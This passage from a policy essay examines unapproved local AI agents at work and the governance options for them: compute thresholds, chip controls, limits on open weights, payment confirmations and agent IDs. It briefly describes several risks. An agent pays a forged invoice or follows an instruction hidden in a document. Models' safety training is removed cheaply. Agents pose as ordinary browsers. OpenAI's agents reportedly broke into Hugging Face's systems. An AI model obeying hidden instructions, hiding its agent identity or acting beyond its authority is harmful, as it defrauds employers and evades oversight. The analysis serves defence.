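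Epoch AI's index allows a newer estimate. A Qwen 3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, released in February 2026, scores 144.9. The best closed model scored 144.6 at the end of March 2025 and 147.1 in mid-April, so the small model was 10 or 11 months behind. Comparing scores gives almost the same lag. The best closed model of February 2026 scored 156.6, about 12 points higher, and a gain of that size takes about 10 months at the usual pace. But given the margin of error in the small model's score, the lag could be anywhere from 3 to 14 months. The score is also for the version its developer hosts, and a compressed copy on a laptop would do slightly worse.

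| What is compared with the best closed models | Date of the comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, many benchmarks combined | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Best open-weight models, cyber tasks (AISI) | June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight models, reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Best open-weight models, cyber tasks (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
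| Models for one consumer graphics card | August 2025 | 6 to 12 months |
| The same, calculated from Epoch AI's scores | February 2026 | 10 to 11 months |

So the models that are beyond every vendor control are probably about ten months behind the best ones. AISI regards this lag as time for defenders to prepare, and by this estimate they have a few more months before a capability reaches laptops than before it reaches cloud hosts.

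For most shadow AI, the lag hardly matters. The best models of early 2025 could already summarise a spreadsheet of supplier payments. If the analyst's laptop can run a model that good, she doesn't need the latest one.

### What small models do worse as agents

Small models fall further behind large ones on tasks with many steps. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and any mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 61% of such tasks (0.99⁵⁰), while one that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes about 36%. A difference that a chatbot user would barely notice can therefore make an agent unreliable, although real agents do better than this because they can correct some mistakes.

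There is little direct evidence about small models. An unsigned blog post by Neoteric (2026) reports results on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether an agent can fix real software bugs. Qwen3.6 27B solved 77.2% of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7, the leading model that month, solved 87.6%. The small model did well, but it failed almost twice as often (22.8% against 12.4%).

AISI's tests show the same weakness in large open-weight models. One simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. Small models probably have more trouble with both.

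Better software around the model can make up for some of this. Ansari points out that a modest model can become a powerful agent when it has tools, a memory and several attempts at each problem. But extra attempts take time, and a laptop already runs the model slowly. Long tasks also fill the laptop's memory.

A weaker agent isn't necessarily safer for the employer, because it runs with the same privileges as a stronger one and is more likely to misread an instruction or overwrite the wrong file.

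### Most known shadow AI still reaches a vendor

Local models may be a minor problem if hardly anyone uses them for unapproved work. Most known shadow AI use involves the consumer products of a few large companies, so those vendors can see most of what employers miss.

The best usage data support this. Netskope (2026), which sells network security tools, found that 30% of AI users at its customers used only personal AI apps and another 14% used both personal and company ones. The share using personal apps had been falling for years but levelled off around March and has since risen slightly. ChatGPT was still the most popular chatbot, ahead of Claude. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026), which uses browser records Akamai acquired with the security company LayerX, also shows that use is concentrated in a few apps. The four most popular each reach a large part of the workforce,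 while those after the tenth reach less than 5% of it. More than 60% of ChatGPT conversations ran through personal accounts.

Some use that looks corporate is also outside the employer's control. When employees signed in with a company email address, 14.4% of their conversations took place on a personal subscription. The vendor can see these conversations too.

There seems to be no published figure for the share of AI use that is local. The closest is Netskope's finding that 41% of organisations use Ollama, up from 33% in its 2025 research. Like the OpenClaw figure, this is a share of organisations, not of users. It could be that high even if only about one in 1,900 employees used Ollama, assuming every organisation had 1,000 employees and use were evenly spread. The true share of employees is probably higher, but many of these users will have permission, because companies also choose local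 models to save money and keep control of their data.

Local models probably account for no more than a few per cent of unapproved use, though this is a guess. The data are biased towards vendors' products, because Netskope and LayerX record network traffic and browser activity, and a prompt to a local model produces neither. Gomes makes the same point about cloud hosts, whose monitoring doesn't cover local tools. If local use were growing quickly, the usual sources would show little more than an increase in downloads.

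Even when a vendor can see how its AI is being used, its filters and reviewers look for breaches of its own rules, such as attempts to write malware, not breaches of an employer's policy. The counterargument therefore works well for misuse that vendors forbid, but is weak for the leaks and careless decisions that worry employers most.

It is also weaker for people who mean to cause harm, because they have a reason to avoid vendors. Local models could account for a larger share of deliberate misuse than their small share of ordinary office use.

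### Data that stays in the company

An employer that worries mainly about leaks may prefer a local model to a private chatbot account. The spreadsheet stays on the analyst's laptop, no vendor stores it, and nobody can use it to train another model. AISI lists private hosting among the benefits of open-weight models. Such models can also help with security. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026, Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

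The benefit is smaller if the local model runs an agent that can open websites or send email, because the agent can still pass the spreadsheet on, either by mistake or by following an instruction hidden in an invoice. With no vendor involved, only the employer can notice.

If an employer ran an approved model on its own server, the data would stay in-house and the employer could keep its own logs. It would also have to do the misuse checks that vendors now do, and few employers have experience with that.

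## What governance through computing hardware can and cannot reach

A developer can't control a model running on a user's laptop, but the model began in a data centre, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. Compute governance uses this dependence on chips to give a state some influence over AI without requiring it to follow every user. Its supporters designed it for a small number of very large developers, though, and it does little to help an employer find out which AI a finance analyst is running.

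### Why regulators look at chips

AI developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power is the easiest of these to govern. Anyone can copy a published algorithm, but a chip is a physical object with a limited capacity.

A state can detect large clusters of chips, since 20,000 Nvidia H100s draw more than 25 megawatts without cooling. It can block people from using chips, because whoever holds a chip can refuse others access to it. It can also count the chips and measure their speed. It has few companies to deal with, since TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies.

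Even large data centres can be hard to monitor. A developer could hide one underground or inside another industrial site, and a satellite image doesn't show which models a data centre runs.

### The thresholds

Most rules of this kind treat the amount of computation used to train a model as a rough sign of how capable, and therefore how risky, the model is. Computation is measured in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists most of the thresholds below, and Gomes adds the EU's lower one.

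| Rule or proposal | What triggers it | What follows | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | The developer must evaluate the model's safety and test it against attacks | In force |
| EU guidelines | Training with more than 10²³ FLOP, if the model generates text, images or video | The model normally counts as general-purpose AI | Non-binding guidance |
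| US Executive Order 14110 | Training with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer had to report to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Training with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency and incident reports, with penalties of up to $1 million | Enacted in 2025 |
| US Chip Security Act | Export of an advanced AI chip | Some means of checking that nobody has diverted the chip | Before Congress |
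| International agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues | A cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips | Registration and monitoring, alongside a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Proposal |

The EU's rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The European Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A few days before these powers took effect, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). By late November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Andrš (2026) warns in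 *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that developers can't assume a model they use only in-house is exempt.

The United States has relied more on controlling where chips go. It has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but has changed its approach several times. Gomes describes a January 2025 rule that capped how much computing power companies and countries could import. The government withdrew it four months later. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue.

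None of the training thresholds covers inference, as Ansari also points out. The analyst could run a model continuously for years without triggering any of them.

### A laptop next to 10²⁵

Her use would hardly register even if the thresholds did count it. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token and needs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. For a model with 30 billion parameters:

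2 × 30 billion = 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token

6 × 10¹⁰ × 1 million tokens = 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

The EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is about 170 million times the computation needed to process a million tokens, the length of several novels. A laptop that writes seven tokens a second, a realistic speed for a model of this size, would take 40 hours to produce that much text. If it ran all year without a break, it would use about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so reaching the threshold in a year would take some 750,000 such laptops.

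Local use across many laptops could add up to as much computation as a regulated training run, even if no single laptop did anything unusual. A computing threshold for use would be pointless unless a regulator could identify those laptops and add up their computation.

A model that fits on a laptop may also have stayed below the threshold while its developer was training it. Rahman uses a standard formula that multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and by six. If the developer trains the same model on 30 trillion tokens:

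6 × 30 billion × 30 trillion = 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about half the EU threshold, before any later rounds of training. The model would still pass the 10²³ mark for general-purpose AI, but its developer would avoid the strictest duties. Gomes also points out that removing a model's safeguards takes too little computation to count as a significant modification under the EU guidelines.

The proposal to register clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s has by far the lowest hardware limit in the table, but it would also miss a lot of AI use. Sixteen H100s with 80 GB of memory each hold 1,280 GB, and a model with a trillion parameters takes about 500 GB at 4 bits per parameter. A company could therefore run such a model for its staff on an unregistered server. The proposal aims to limit training, so this gap isn't a flaw in it. Research on spreading training over many sites is a bigger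 worry for that aim, because it could make large training runs harder to find.

### What a cloud host could check

Cloud hosts could help enforce rules on AI training, since developers rent much of their computing power. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose that hosts check large customers much as banks check theirs. Before a customer uses more than a set amount of computing power, the host would verify who the customer is, who owns it and what the work is for. The host would report high-risk customers to the government and could refuse to serve them.

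The host wouldn't need to read any of the customer's data to apply such a limit, because it already bills by the chip-hour. Sastry and colleagues assume that an H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second at its peak and manages 30% of that in practice. At that rate:

10²⁵ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds ≈ 9.4 million chip-hours

A customer would need 4,000 chips for about 14 weeks. At $5.60 per chip-hour, the price used in the same paper, that would cost about $52 million. A host is unlikely to overlook such a customer. By comparison, an analyst who rents one chip for an hour each working day uses about 250 chip-hours a year.

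In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that hosts protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers do and cut off customers who break the rules. They think hosts can probably distinguish training from inference at large scale and measure how much computation each customer uses. But without access to a customer's code and data, a host can't tell what data went into a model or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

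These proposals mostly do not cover small users. Egan and Heim write that a threshold low enough to cover every AI model would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. They leave the question of inference open. Heim and colleagues also exclude services that offer ready-made models, which most agents use.

Experience in banking suggests that such checks need enforcement. According to Egan and Heim, US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports. Some customers then split their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. AI developers could similarly divide work between several hosts. The hosts would have to share information about their customers to detect this, which US antitrust law may restrict.

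Executive Order 14110 called for identity checks on foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it. Hosts can still help after an incident. Sastry and colleagues note that if investigators trace harmful output to a model in a data centre, the host can shut the model down and help identify who deployed it. A model running on a laptop has no outside host that could do this.

### Do local agents defeat compute governance?

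The scale of these numbers invites a sceptical argument:

1. Compute governance depends on large concentrations of chips.
2. A useful agent can run without one.
3. Anyone can download the weights of capable models.
4. Much of the harm from AI comes from how people use it.

Therefore, compute governance will lose its hold on that harm as local agents spread.

Defenders of governance through computing hardware accept that it cannot reach small-scale use. Sastry and colleagues say that regulating every deployment is neither feasible nor desirable, and they recommend leaving consumer hardware alone. They target frontier training and mass deployment. Mass deployment takes a lot of hardware, and inference already made up most of the AI computation in data centres when they wrote (Nvidia put the share at 80% to 90%).

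This reply works as long as most people use models in data centres, as they still seem to do. But Sastry and colleagues concede in a footnote that a model whose weights are public can be widely deployed without any one owner having a lot of computing power. The 750,000 laptops would be a mass deployment without a data centre.

Defenders of hardware governance argue that rules on training can influence which models are available to download, since a model must be trained before it can be released. This influence is weaker when the developer is abroad or the model is small. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 despite US export restrictions, and a model made for laptops may fall below the thresholds at which the rules apply.

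Sastry and colleagues want rules for models that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen to apply during development. Such a model could cause enormous harm even if only one person used it, and no regulator could find every copy. Their argument is convincing for models that developers have yet to train or release, but rules on development do nothing about models already on people's laptops.

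Controls can also delay the spread of a capability that they can't stop. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) examines what happens as training becomes cheaper. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

Two trends explain most of that fall. The amount of computation a dollar buys doubled about every two years, or fourfold over four years. Better algorithms halved the computation needed every nine months, reducing it about 40-fold over the same period. Together they would cut the cost about 160-fold, close to the actual drop of at least 200-fold.

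Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this progress. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given quality. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model. The largest developers also benefit from the performance effect, so they usually reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. Others reach those capabilities later, while the largest developers continue to advance.

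The lead matters little for tasks with a natural ceiling on performance, such as summarising supplier payments. In computer security, it can give defenders time to find and fix flaws before weaker models can exploit them. It may help defenders less in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one.

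Sastry and colleagues suggest that compute governance may delay the spread of capabilities rather than prevent it. They want society to use the delay to build defences, with the help of the large computers that states can still govern. For models that fit on a single consumer graphics card, the delay is currently about ten months. A software company can fix many flaws in that time, but preparing a health system for a new biological threat would probably take longer. A developer can also shorten the delay by publishing its model's weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

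The sceptical argument is therefore right about ordinary agents, including most shadow AI, but compute governance was never meant to control them. The argument gives no reason to drop rules on frontier training, which matter more if nobody can recall the resulting models.

### Controls inside the chip

Some proposals would build the controls into the chips. The US Chip Security Act, the closest of these to becoming law, aims to stop smugglers from taking AI chips to China. Gomes cites a US case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months.

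The bill would require a way to check the location of exported chips, such as inspections, statements from the companies that hold them or signals from the chips. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Congressman Bill Foster that the company could implement the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, has nothing from Nvidia in writing, and the company did not respond to questions about his account.

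In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March allows "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be unannounced, so a smuggler could prepare for them. That version also gives the government up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point about inspections is sensible. Congress may still include the bill in the annual defence act, whose final text is due in December.

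Location checks don't show what a chip computes. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that would carry a digital licence that a regulator would renew periodically. Without a valid licence, the chip would slow down or stop. FlexHEG, a design that Gomes favours, would put a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to check whether the chip's work follows agreed rules. In Gomes's version, chips would keep signed records of large training runs, tie the most capable models to registered installations and report regularly that they comply.

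Much of this is far from ready. Sastry and colleagues called enforcement through chips "highly speculative" in 2024. Gomes thinks parts of it are available now, but says proving how much computation went into training, without revealing secrets, remains a research problem at large scale. Most existing secure areas are on general-purpose processors, which limits their use for AI. In one set of tests Gomes cites, graphics chips ran the models 12 times as fast as those processors on average.

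Old hardware would keep running for years. Gomes replies that rules can start with new products, as the phase-out of leaded petrol did. This is reasonable for frontier training, since leading developers keep buying new chips in bulk, but it works less well for laptops. A company that replaces a quarter of its laptops each year would need four years to replace them all, and the old ones would become more capable in the meantime as small models improved.

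Extending the controls to every chip would also make the task much larger. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of advanced chips in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Their main privacy safeguard is to exclude all other chips from the controls. People use ordinary computers for their health, finances and politics, so monitoring those machines could expose almost any part of their lives.

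Hackers and governments could also try to use the power to switch off chips for other aims. Gomes accepts that officials could use it against legitimate research or a favoured company's competitors. He would require several parties to approve any shutdown, keep public records and let the powers expire unless lawmakers renew them. These safeguards are sensible for data centres but would be much harder to apply to hundreds of millions of personal computers, especially in a country without independent courts.

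Even perfect on-chip controls would have trouble recognising shadow AI. Sastry and colleagues explain that a chip receives only a stream of very simple instructions. It might be possible to detect the pattern of a language model in that stream, but identifying shadow AI also requires knowing that the user was doing work and that her employer had not approved the tool. An employer can get this information much more easily from the software on its own laptops.

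### Whether to restrict open weights

If the state can't control a model after its release, it could try to prevent the release. Gomes compares model weights to strong encryption, whose export the United States failed to contain in the 1990s because anyone could copy the code. Gomes also expects restrictions to push use out of auditors' sight unless people have a supervised alternative.

He is also concerned about fairness. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the graphics chips that AI needs. For many of the others, downloading a model is the most practical way to run AI without sending their data abroad.

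The case for limits on publishing a model's weights is that publication gives up control for good, as Pilz and colleagues point out. Users can also remove the model's safeguards cheaply. According to Sastry and colleagues, researchers with one graphics chip and $200 trained Meta's Llama 2 Chat to answer most harmful requests. Someone who obtains a model's weights also avoids the expense of training it. Sastry and colleagues note that nuclear controls face no equivalent problem, since someone who obtains the design of a bomb still has to obtain the uranium.

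Gomes replies that closed models have the same weakness. In a 2024 experiment, researchers undid the safety training of an OpenAI model with ten examples and less than 20 cents, using the company's own service for customising models. The experiment showed that OpenAI's checks were poor, but OpenAI could still inspect the examples that customers upload, test the customised model or withdraw the service. Meta can't do any of this to a copy of Llama on someone else's computer.

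As with workplace bans, the evidence shows that some people evade restrictions, but not how many others give up. Gomes accepts that limiting access can reduce real risks, particularly from models with extreme capabilities, but claims that displacement may cancel some of the benefit.

How much a restriction achieves probably depends on whether people have a substitute. If a government restricted models that can summarise spreadsheets, employees could use copies that are already on millions of computers. The government would lose sight of some use and prevent very little. If only one unreleased model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, a would-be attacker has nothing to download, so restricting it works until someone steals the model or another developer publishes an equally capable one.

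Limits on release therefore make sense for a few models with new and dangerous abilities, as long as governments treat the limits as temporary. In the meantime, a supervised service could give researchers and poorer countries access to such a model. Gomes expects monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more AI use visible to auditors, though people who want to avoid oversight would still look for unmonitored alternatives.

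## Controls that work without knowing where the AI runs

Nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. But an agent that does more than write text usually needs a service that somebody else owns, such as a mail server, a shop or a bank. The owner can set conditions on using the service without knowing what software is sending the request.

To test such controls, suppose the finance analyst runs an agent with a local model on her home computer, and nobody else knows about it. The agent reads her work email and finds a forged invoice for $4,800, which appears to come from a regular supplier but gives a fraudster's account number. The agent signs in to the company's online bank with her password and pays the invoice, and the bank can see only that a customer is paying a bill.

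Forged invoices fool people too, so companies and banks had defences against them long before agents existed.

### Limits on what the account can do

If the analyst's account can prepare payments but only a colleague can release them, the agent can't pay the forger by itself. The colleague needs to check the account number but doesn't need to know about the agent. The control fails if the colleague approves everything, or if the company requires a second approval only for payments above $5,000.

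An agent can easily get around a limit on single payments, even by accident, by making ten small payments instead of one large one. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that also limits the total. It uses the same record of who may do what for employees and agents, and it sets aside the amount of a payment before issuing a single-use credential. Suppose the analyst may spend $5,000 a day and her agent submits two payments of $4,000 at the same moment. A system that checks both before recording either will let both through. If the system sets aside $4,000 for the first payment before checking the second, only $1,000 is left and the second payment fails.

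A company could also give an agent its own credentials, which give access only to what the task requires and soon expire. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes agent identities that are valid for minutes. Most companies instead give software a "service account" with long-lived credentials and standing permissions that nobody reviews. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes keeping the agent's keys in hardware, so that nobody can copy them, and having a person sign a mandate for each limited job. If the agent's mandate had allowed only payments of up to $1,000 to known accounts, it could not have paid the forged invoice.

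But somebody has to set up such credentials, and the analyst has given the agent her own password instead. An expiry time achieves little if the agent can sign in again. Narrow agent credentials therefore mainly help companies that know about their agents. To restrain an unknown agent, a company has to limit what the employee's own account can do.

The evidence for tightening permissions is indirect. Amazon's 13-hour outage shows the damage an agent can do with permissions it should not have had, but nobody seems to have measured how much harm tighter permissions prevent when the agent is unapproved. Tighter permissions also slow people down, and slow official procedures are one reason employees turn to unapproved tools.

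### Asking the account holder to confirm

The bank could hold the payment until the analyst confirms it. That would stop the forgery if she noticed the unfamiliar account number, whether or not the bank suspected an agent.

If the bank emails her a code, or texts it to a phone that copies messages to her computer, the agent can read the code and enter it. The bank needs an answer from a device that the agent can't operate. The request also has to show the amount and the recipient, because she can't check those details if the message only asks her to approve a sign-in.

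People also stop reading requests that arrive too often. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) warns of this and adds that people tend to trust automated systems without checking them enough. If the analyst handles 40 invoices a month, she will soon approve them by habit. Suppose the bank asks only about new recipients and payments over $10,000, and three of the 40 qualify. She is more likely to read three requests than 40, and the forged invoice is one of the three because its account number is new. The bank would miss a small duplicate payment to the real supplier, but the company could probably get that money back.

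Sataua (2026), in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, reports that many consumers hesitate to let agents spend their money and still want to make the final click themselves, so shoppers seem willing to accept some confirmation. An employee who installed an agent to avoid clicking may be less willing, particularly when the agent is spending someone else's money.

The bank could also delay first payments to a new account by a day, which leaves time to cancel them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* calls ways of undoing an agent's actions "rollbacks" and notes that banks can already void fraudulent transactions. Once the fraudster has withdrawn the money, though, someone has to bear the loss. If the bank always does, users have less reason to watch their agents. The paper suggests that users pay an insurance premium or part of each loss.

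### The agent that looks like its user

Another idea is to make agents identify themselves. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session or one running agent. The ID would contain a unique identifier and information such as safety certificates or past incidents. If an agent started to malfunction, several websites could report the same ID to the company running the agent, which could shut it down.

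*IDs for AI Systems* suggests that banks ask for IDs when AI systems make large payments. A bank that receives an ID has to make sure that nobody altered it on the way, forged it, or attached a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and digital signatures protect against forgery. To prevent a genuine ID from being attached to a different agent, the ID has to be bound cryptographically to what the agent sends.

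The analyst's agent has no ID and doesn't need one, because it signs in as her and presses the same buttons. To the bank, it looks like a customer without an agent ID, as almost every customer does. The bank can't turn away unidentified agents unless it can recognise them as agents. Identifiers therefore help only if agents carry them voluntarily, or if services require them and can tell which users should have one.

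In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues proposed that banks and other services restrict agents without identifiers. They acknowledged that an agent can imitate a person, and suggested that services could require proof of human identity for risky actions. When an agent is hidden, the ID requirement becomes a check on the human, much like the bank's confirmation request.

Services could instead reward agents for identifying themselves. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes separate channels for agents, with simpler interfaces and higher usage limits. In early 2025 it warned that this incentive might not last, because agents would soon be able to use websites made for people. By 2026, OpenClaw could work in its user's own browser, so the incentive is probably weaker now.

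*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), the most systematic count of agents that identify themselves, examined 30 agents and found no documentation that 21 of them disclosed by default that they were AI. Six explicitly presented themselves to websites as something like an ordinary Chrome browser. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests so that a website could verify where they came from. These were commercial products whose makers have a reputation to protect, so home-made agents are even less likely to identify themselves.

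*IDs for AI Systems* leaves open how IDs would work for agents that people run themselves, but points to Let's Encrypt, a free service that automatically issues security certificates to websites, as a possible model. A similar service for agents would let honest users run their own without losing access to their bank. But a user could lend her ID to someone else, and *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that an ordinary script can also use an authenticated agent identity.

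It may also be possible to trace an agent without an ID. In *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), researchers plant distinctive text, called a canary, for the agent to pick up. The agent's vendor can then search for that text to find the owner. In tests on real agents, simple canaries were almost always detectable when nobody tried to evade them. Other canaries remain detectable when an agent paraphrases the text. However, the analyst's agent has no vendor that could do the search.

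Identifiers also threaten privacy. *IDs for AI Systems* warns that companies could follow an ID across websites, as they do with cookies, and that governments could force vendors to reveal the user behind it. It therefore recommends only limited experiments and says services should remain open to AI systems without IDs.

### What networks and platforms had adopted by late 2026

Technology and payment companies have nevertheless built many identification systems. The table draws on *Provable Authority* for the payment protocols, *Proof-of-Agentness* for web signatures, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* for MCP.

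| System | What it does | What the analyst's agent would need |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol | Ties the user's signed permission to the contents of a transaction | A mandate signed by her |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Authenticates agents to merchants | An identity that the merchant can verify |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (OpenAI and Stripe) | Standardises how agents check out at shops | A seller that uses this checkout |
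| Web Bot Auth | Checks signatures on web requests against registered keys | A registered key |
| MCP's authorisation standard | Controls an agent's access to a tool's server | A token for that server |

The agent needs nothing in the last column as long as the bank's website accepts the analyst's password. Even a signed mandate would protect her only if she checked the account number before signing. If she copied it from the forged invoice, the payment would comply with the protocol and still go to the forger.

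The payment industry is also trying to make these systems work together. In August 2026, Visa, Mastercard and the stablecoin company Rain joined about two dozen firms to standardise how agents get authorisation to pay, according to *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group* (Adams, 2026). A month later, the two card networks and Ant International announced a "Know-Your-Agent" framework for recognising trusted agents. According to *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework*, a 2026 report in The Straits Times, each network would keep its own risk controls. The payments news site PYMNTS expects that no single protocol will win (*The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards*, 2026).

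These announcements describe what companies have built or agreed to build, but give little information about how many payments use it. The networks mostly want merchants to accept agents they might otherwise block, so the systems are designed for agents whose operators want them to be recognised.

A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity shows that the law may also treat an agent as its user. Amazon had obtained a preliminary injunction against Perplexity's AI tool, which can shop on Amazon for its users. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the injunction on 4 August 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the court thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in breach of computer hacking laws. The court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses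 injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). It left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

The early ruling in Amazon's case makes it harder for a website to rely on hacking laws against agents that its own customers send. Rijo goes too far in concluding that no statute now lets retailers bar such traffic, since the court was judging only Amazon's chances under those laws. The ruling gives no obvious reason why a bank couldn't ask every customer to confirm a large payment.

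### Making someone pay for the harm

If the agent acts as its user, the law could hold the user or her employer responsible for what it does. In the invoice case the company lost its own money, so it already has a reason to be careful. Liability matters more when the agent harms outsiders, for example by sending a supplier's confidential prices to a competitor. A company that must pay for such harm, whatever software its employee used, has a reason to restrict accounts and offer safer tools even if no regulator has found the agent.

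*Infrastructure for AI Agents* compares linking an agent to a legally responsible person with using number plates to link cars to drivers. Managers who review the agent's work and the company that employs its user could share the responsibility. In the case of the forged invoice, the link already exists because the bank's records name the analyst's account. Proving why the agent paid would be much harder, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cautions that the reasoning an agent writes down might not reflect how it operates. A rule that places the cost on whoever benefits from the agent's work would not require that proof.

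Liability still depends on somebody noticing the harm and tracing it. If victims trace one leak in four to the company responsible, and the leaks are equally costly, companies pay for only a quarter of the damage and have that much less reason to prevent it. Liability also does little to deter a fraudster abroad or anyone who can't afford to pay. If the analyst is personally liable, she has one more reason to hide her agent.

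*Visibility into AI Agents* suggests a milder version, in which courts consider whether people who run their own agents followed standards such as giving the agent an identifier. That would give honest users a reason to adopt identifiers without shutting out everyone else. The idea is still a proposal, so it is unknown whether it would change what they do.

### Reports from the other side of the transaction

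The person or company a local agent dealt with is often the first outsider to notice a problem. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* therefore proposes that those affected report incidents, since no intermediary can monitor such an agent.

The real supplier will complain that nobody has paid its invoice, but perhaps not for a month. The fraudster's bank could learn of the fraud sooner if other companies report payments to the same account. The bank could then freeze the account, which might protect the next company even if it is too late to help the analyst's company.

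These reports don't have to mention AI, and most would not, because neither the supplier nor the banks know that an agent made the payment. The reports can therefore help stop fraud, but they reveal very little about how many hidden agents there are.

Specialised reporting systems for AI might reveal more, but in early 2025 *Infrastructure for AI Agents* found none that committed governments or industry to respond. The paper also left open who should handle incidents involving agents on people's own computers. Agents could also flood such a system with convincing false reports. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour by agents as less mature.

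### Preparing before a capability spreads

The bank's delay and the colleague's second look would be useful even if AI did not exist. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls for much more preparation of this kind. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability, taking as given that the capability exists and who has it.

The measures fall into three groups according to when they take effect. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less attractive, for instance through the threat of punishment. Defence makes the use less likely to succeed, as when a colleague rejects a forged invoice. Remedy limits the damage afterwards, as when a bank recovers the money. All three can work without anyone identifying the agent.

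They argue that such measures matter more as training gets cheaper and capable models spread. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread, during which society can prepare.

If the best closed models learn to imitate a supplier's entire correspondence convincingly, models that run on one consumer graphics card might follow about ten months later, assuming the current lag holds. In that time, the analyst's company could start requiring someone to phone the supplier, on a number already on file, before accepting new bank details. This check costs almost nothing and also works against human forgers.

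Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short. AI could advance so fast that several threats arrive together, or a new technique could suddenly and greatly increase the danger from models people already have. She proposes lengthening the buffer by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier and delaying their public release.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a similar case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. Their best evidence comes from computer security. Free tools have for years found flaws far faster than people can, and they are now used mainly for defence. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the early internet went through a painful period when teenagers could bring down major websites. With AI, a longer period of that sort could be very harmful. Resilience also requires many agencies, companies and local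 bodies to act, and they think the US government has a poor record of organising such work.

### When there is no service to check the action

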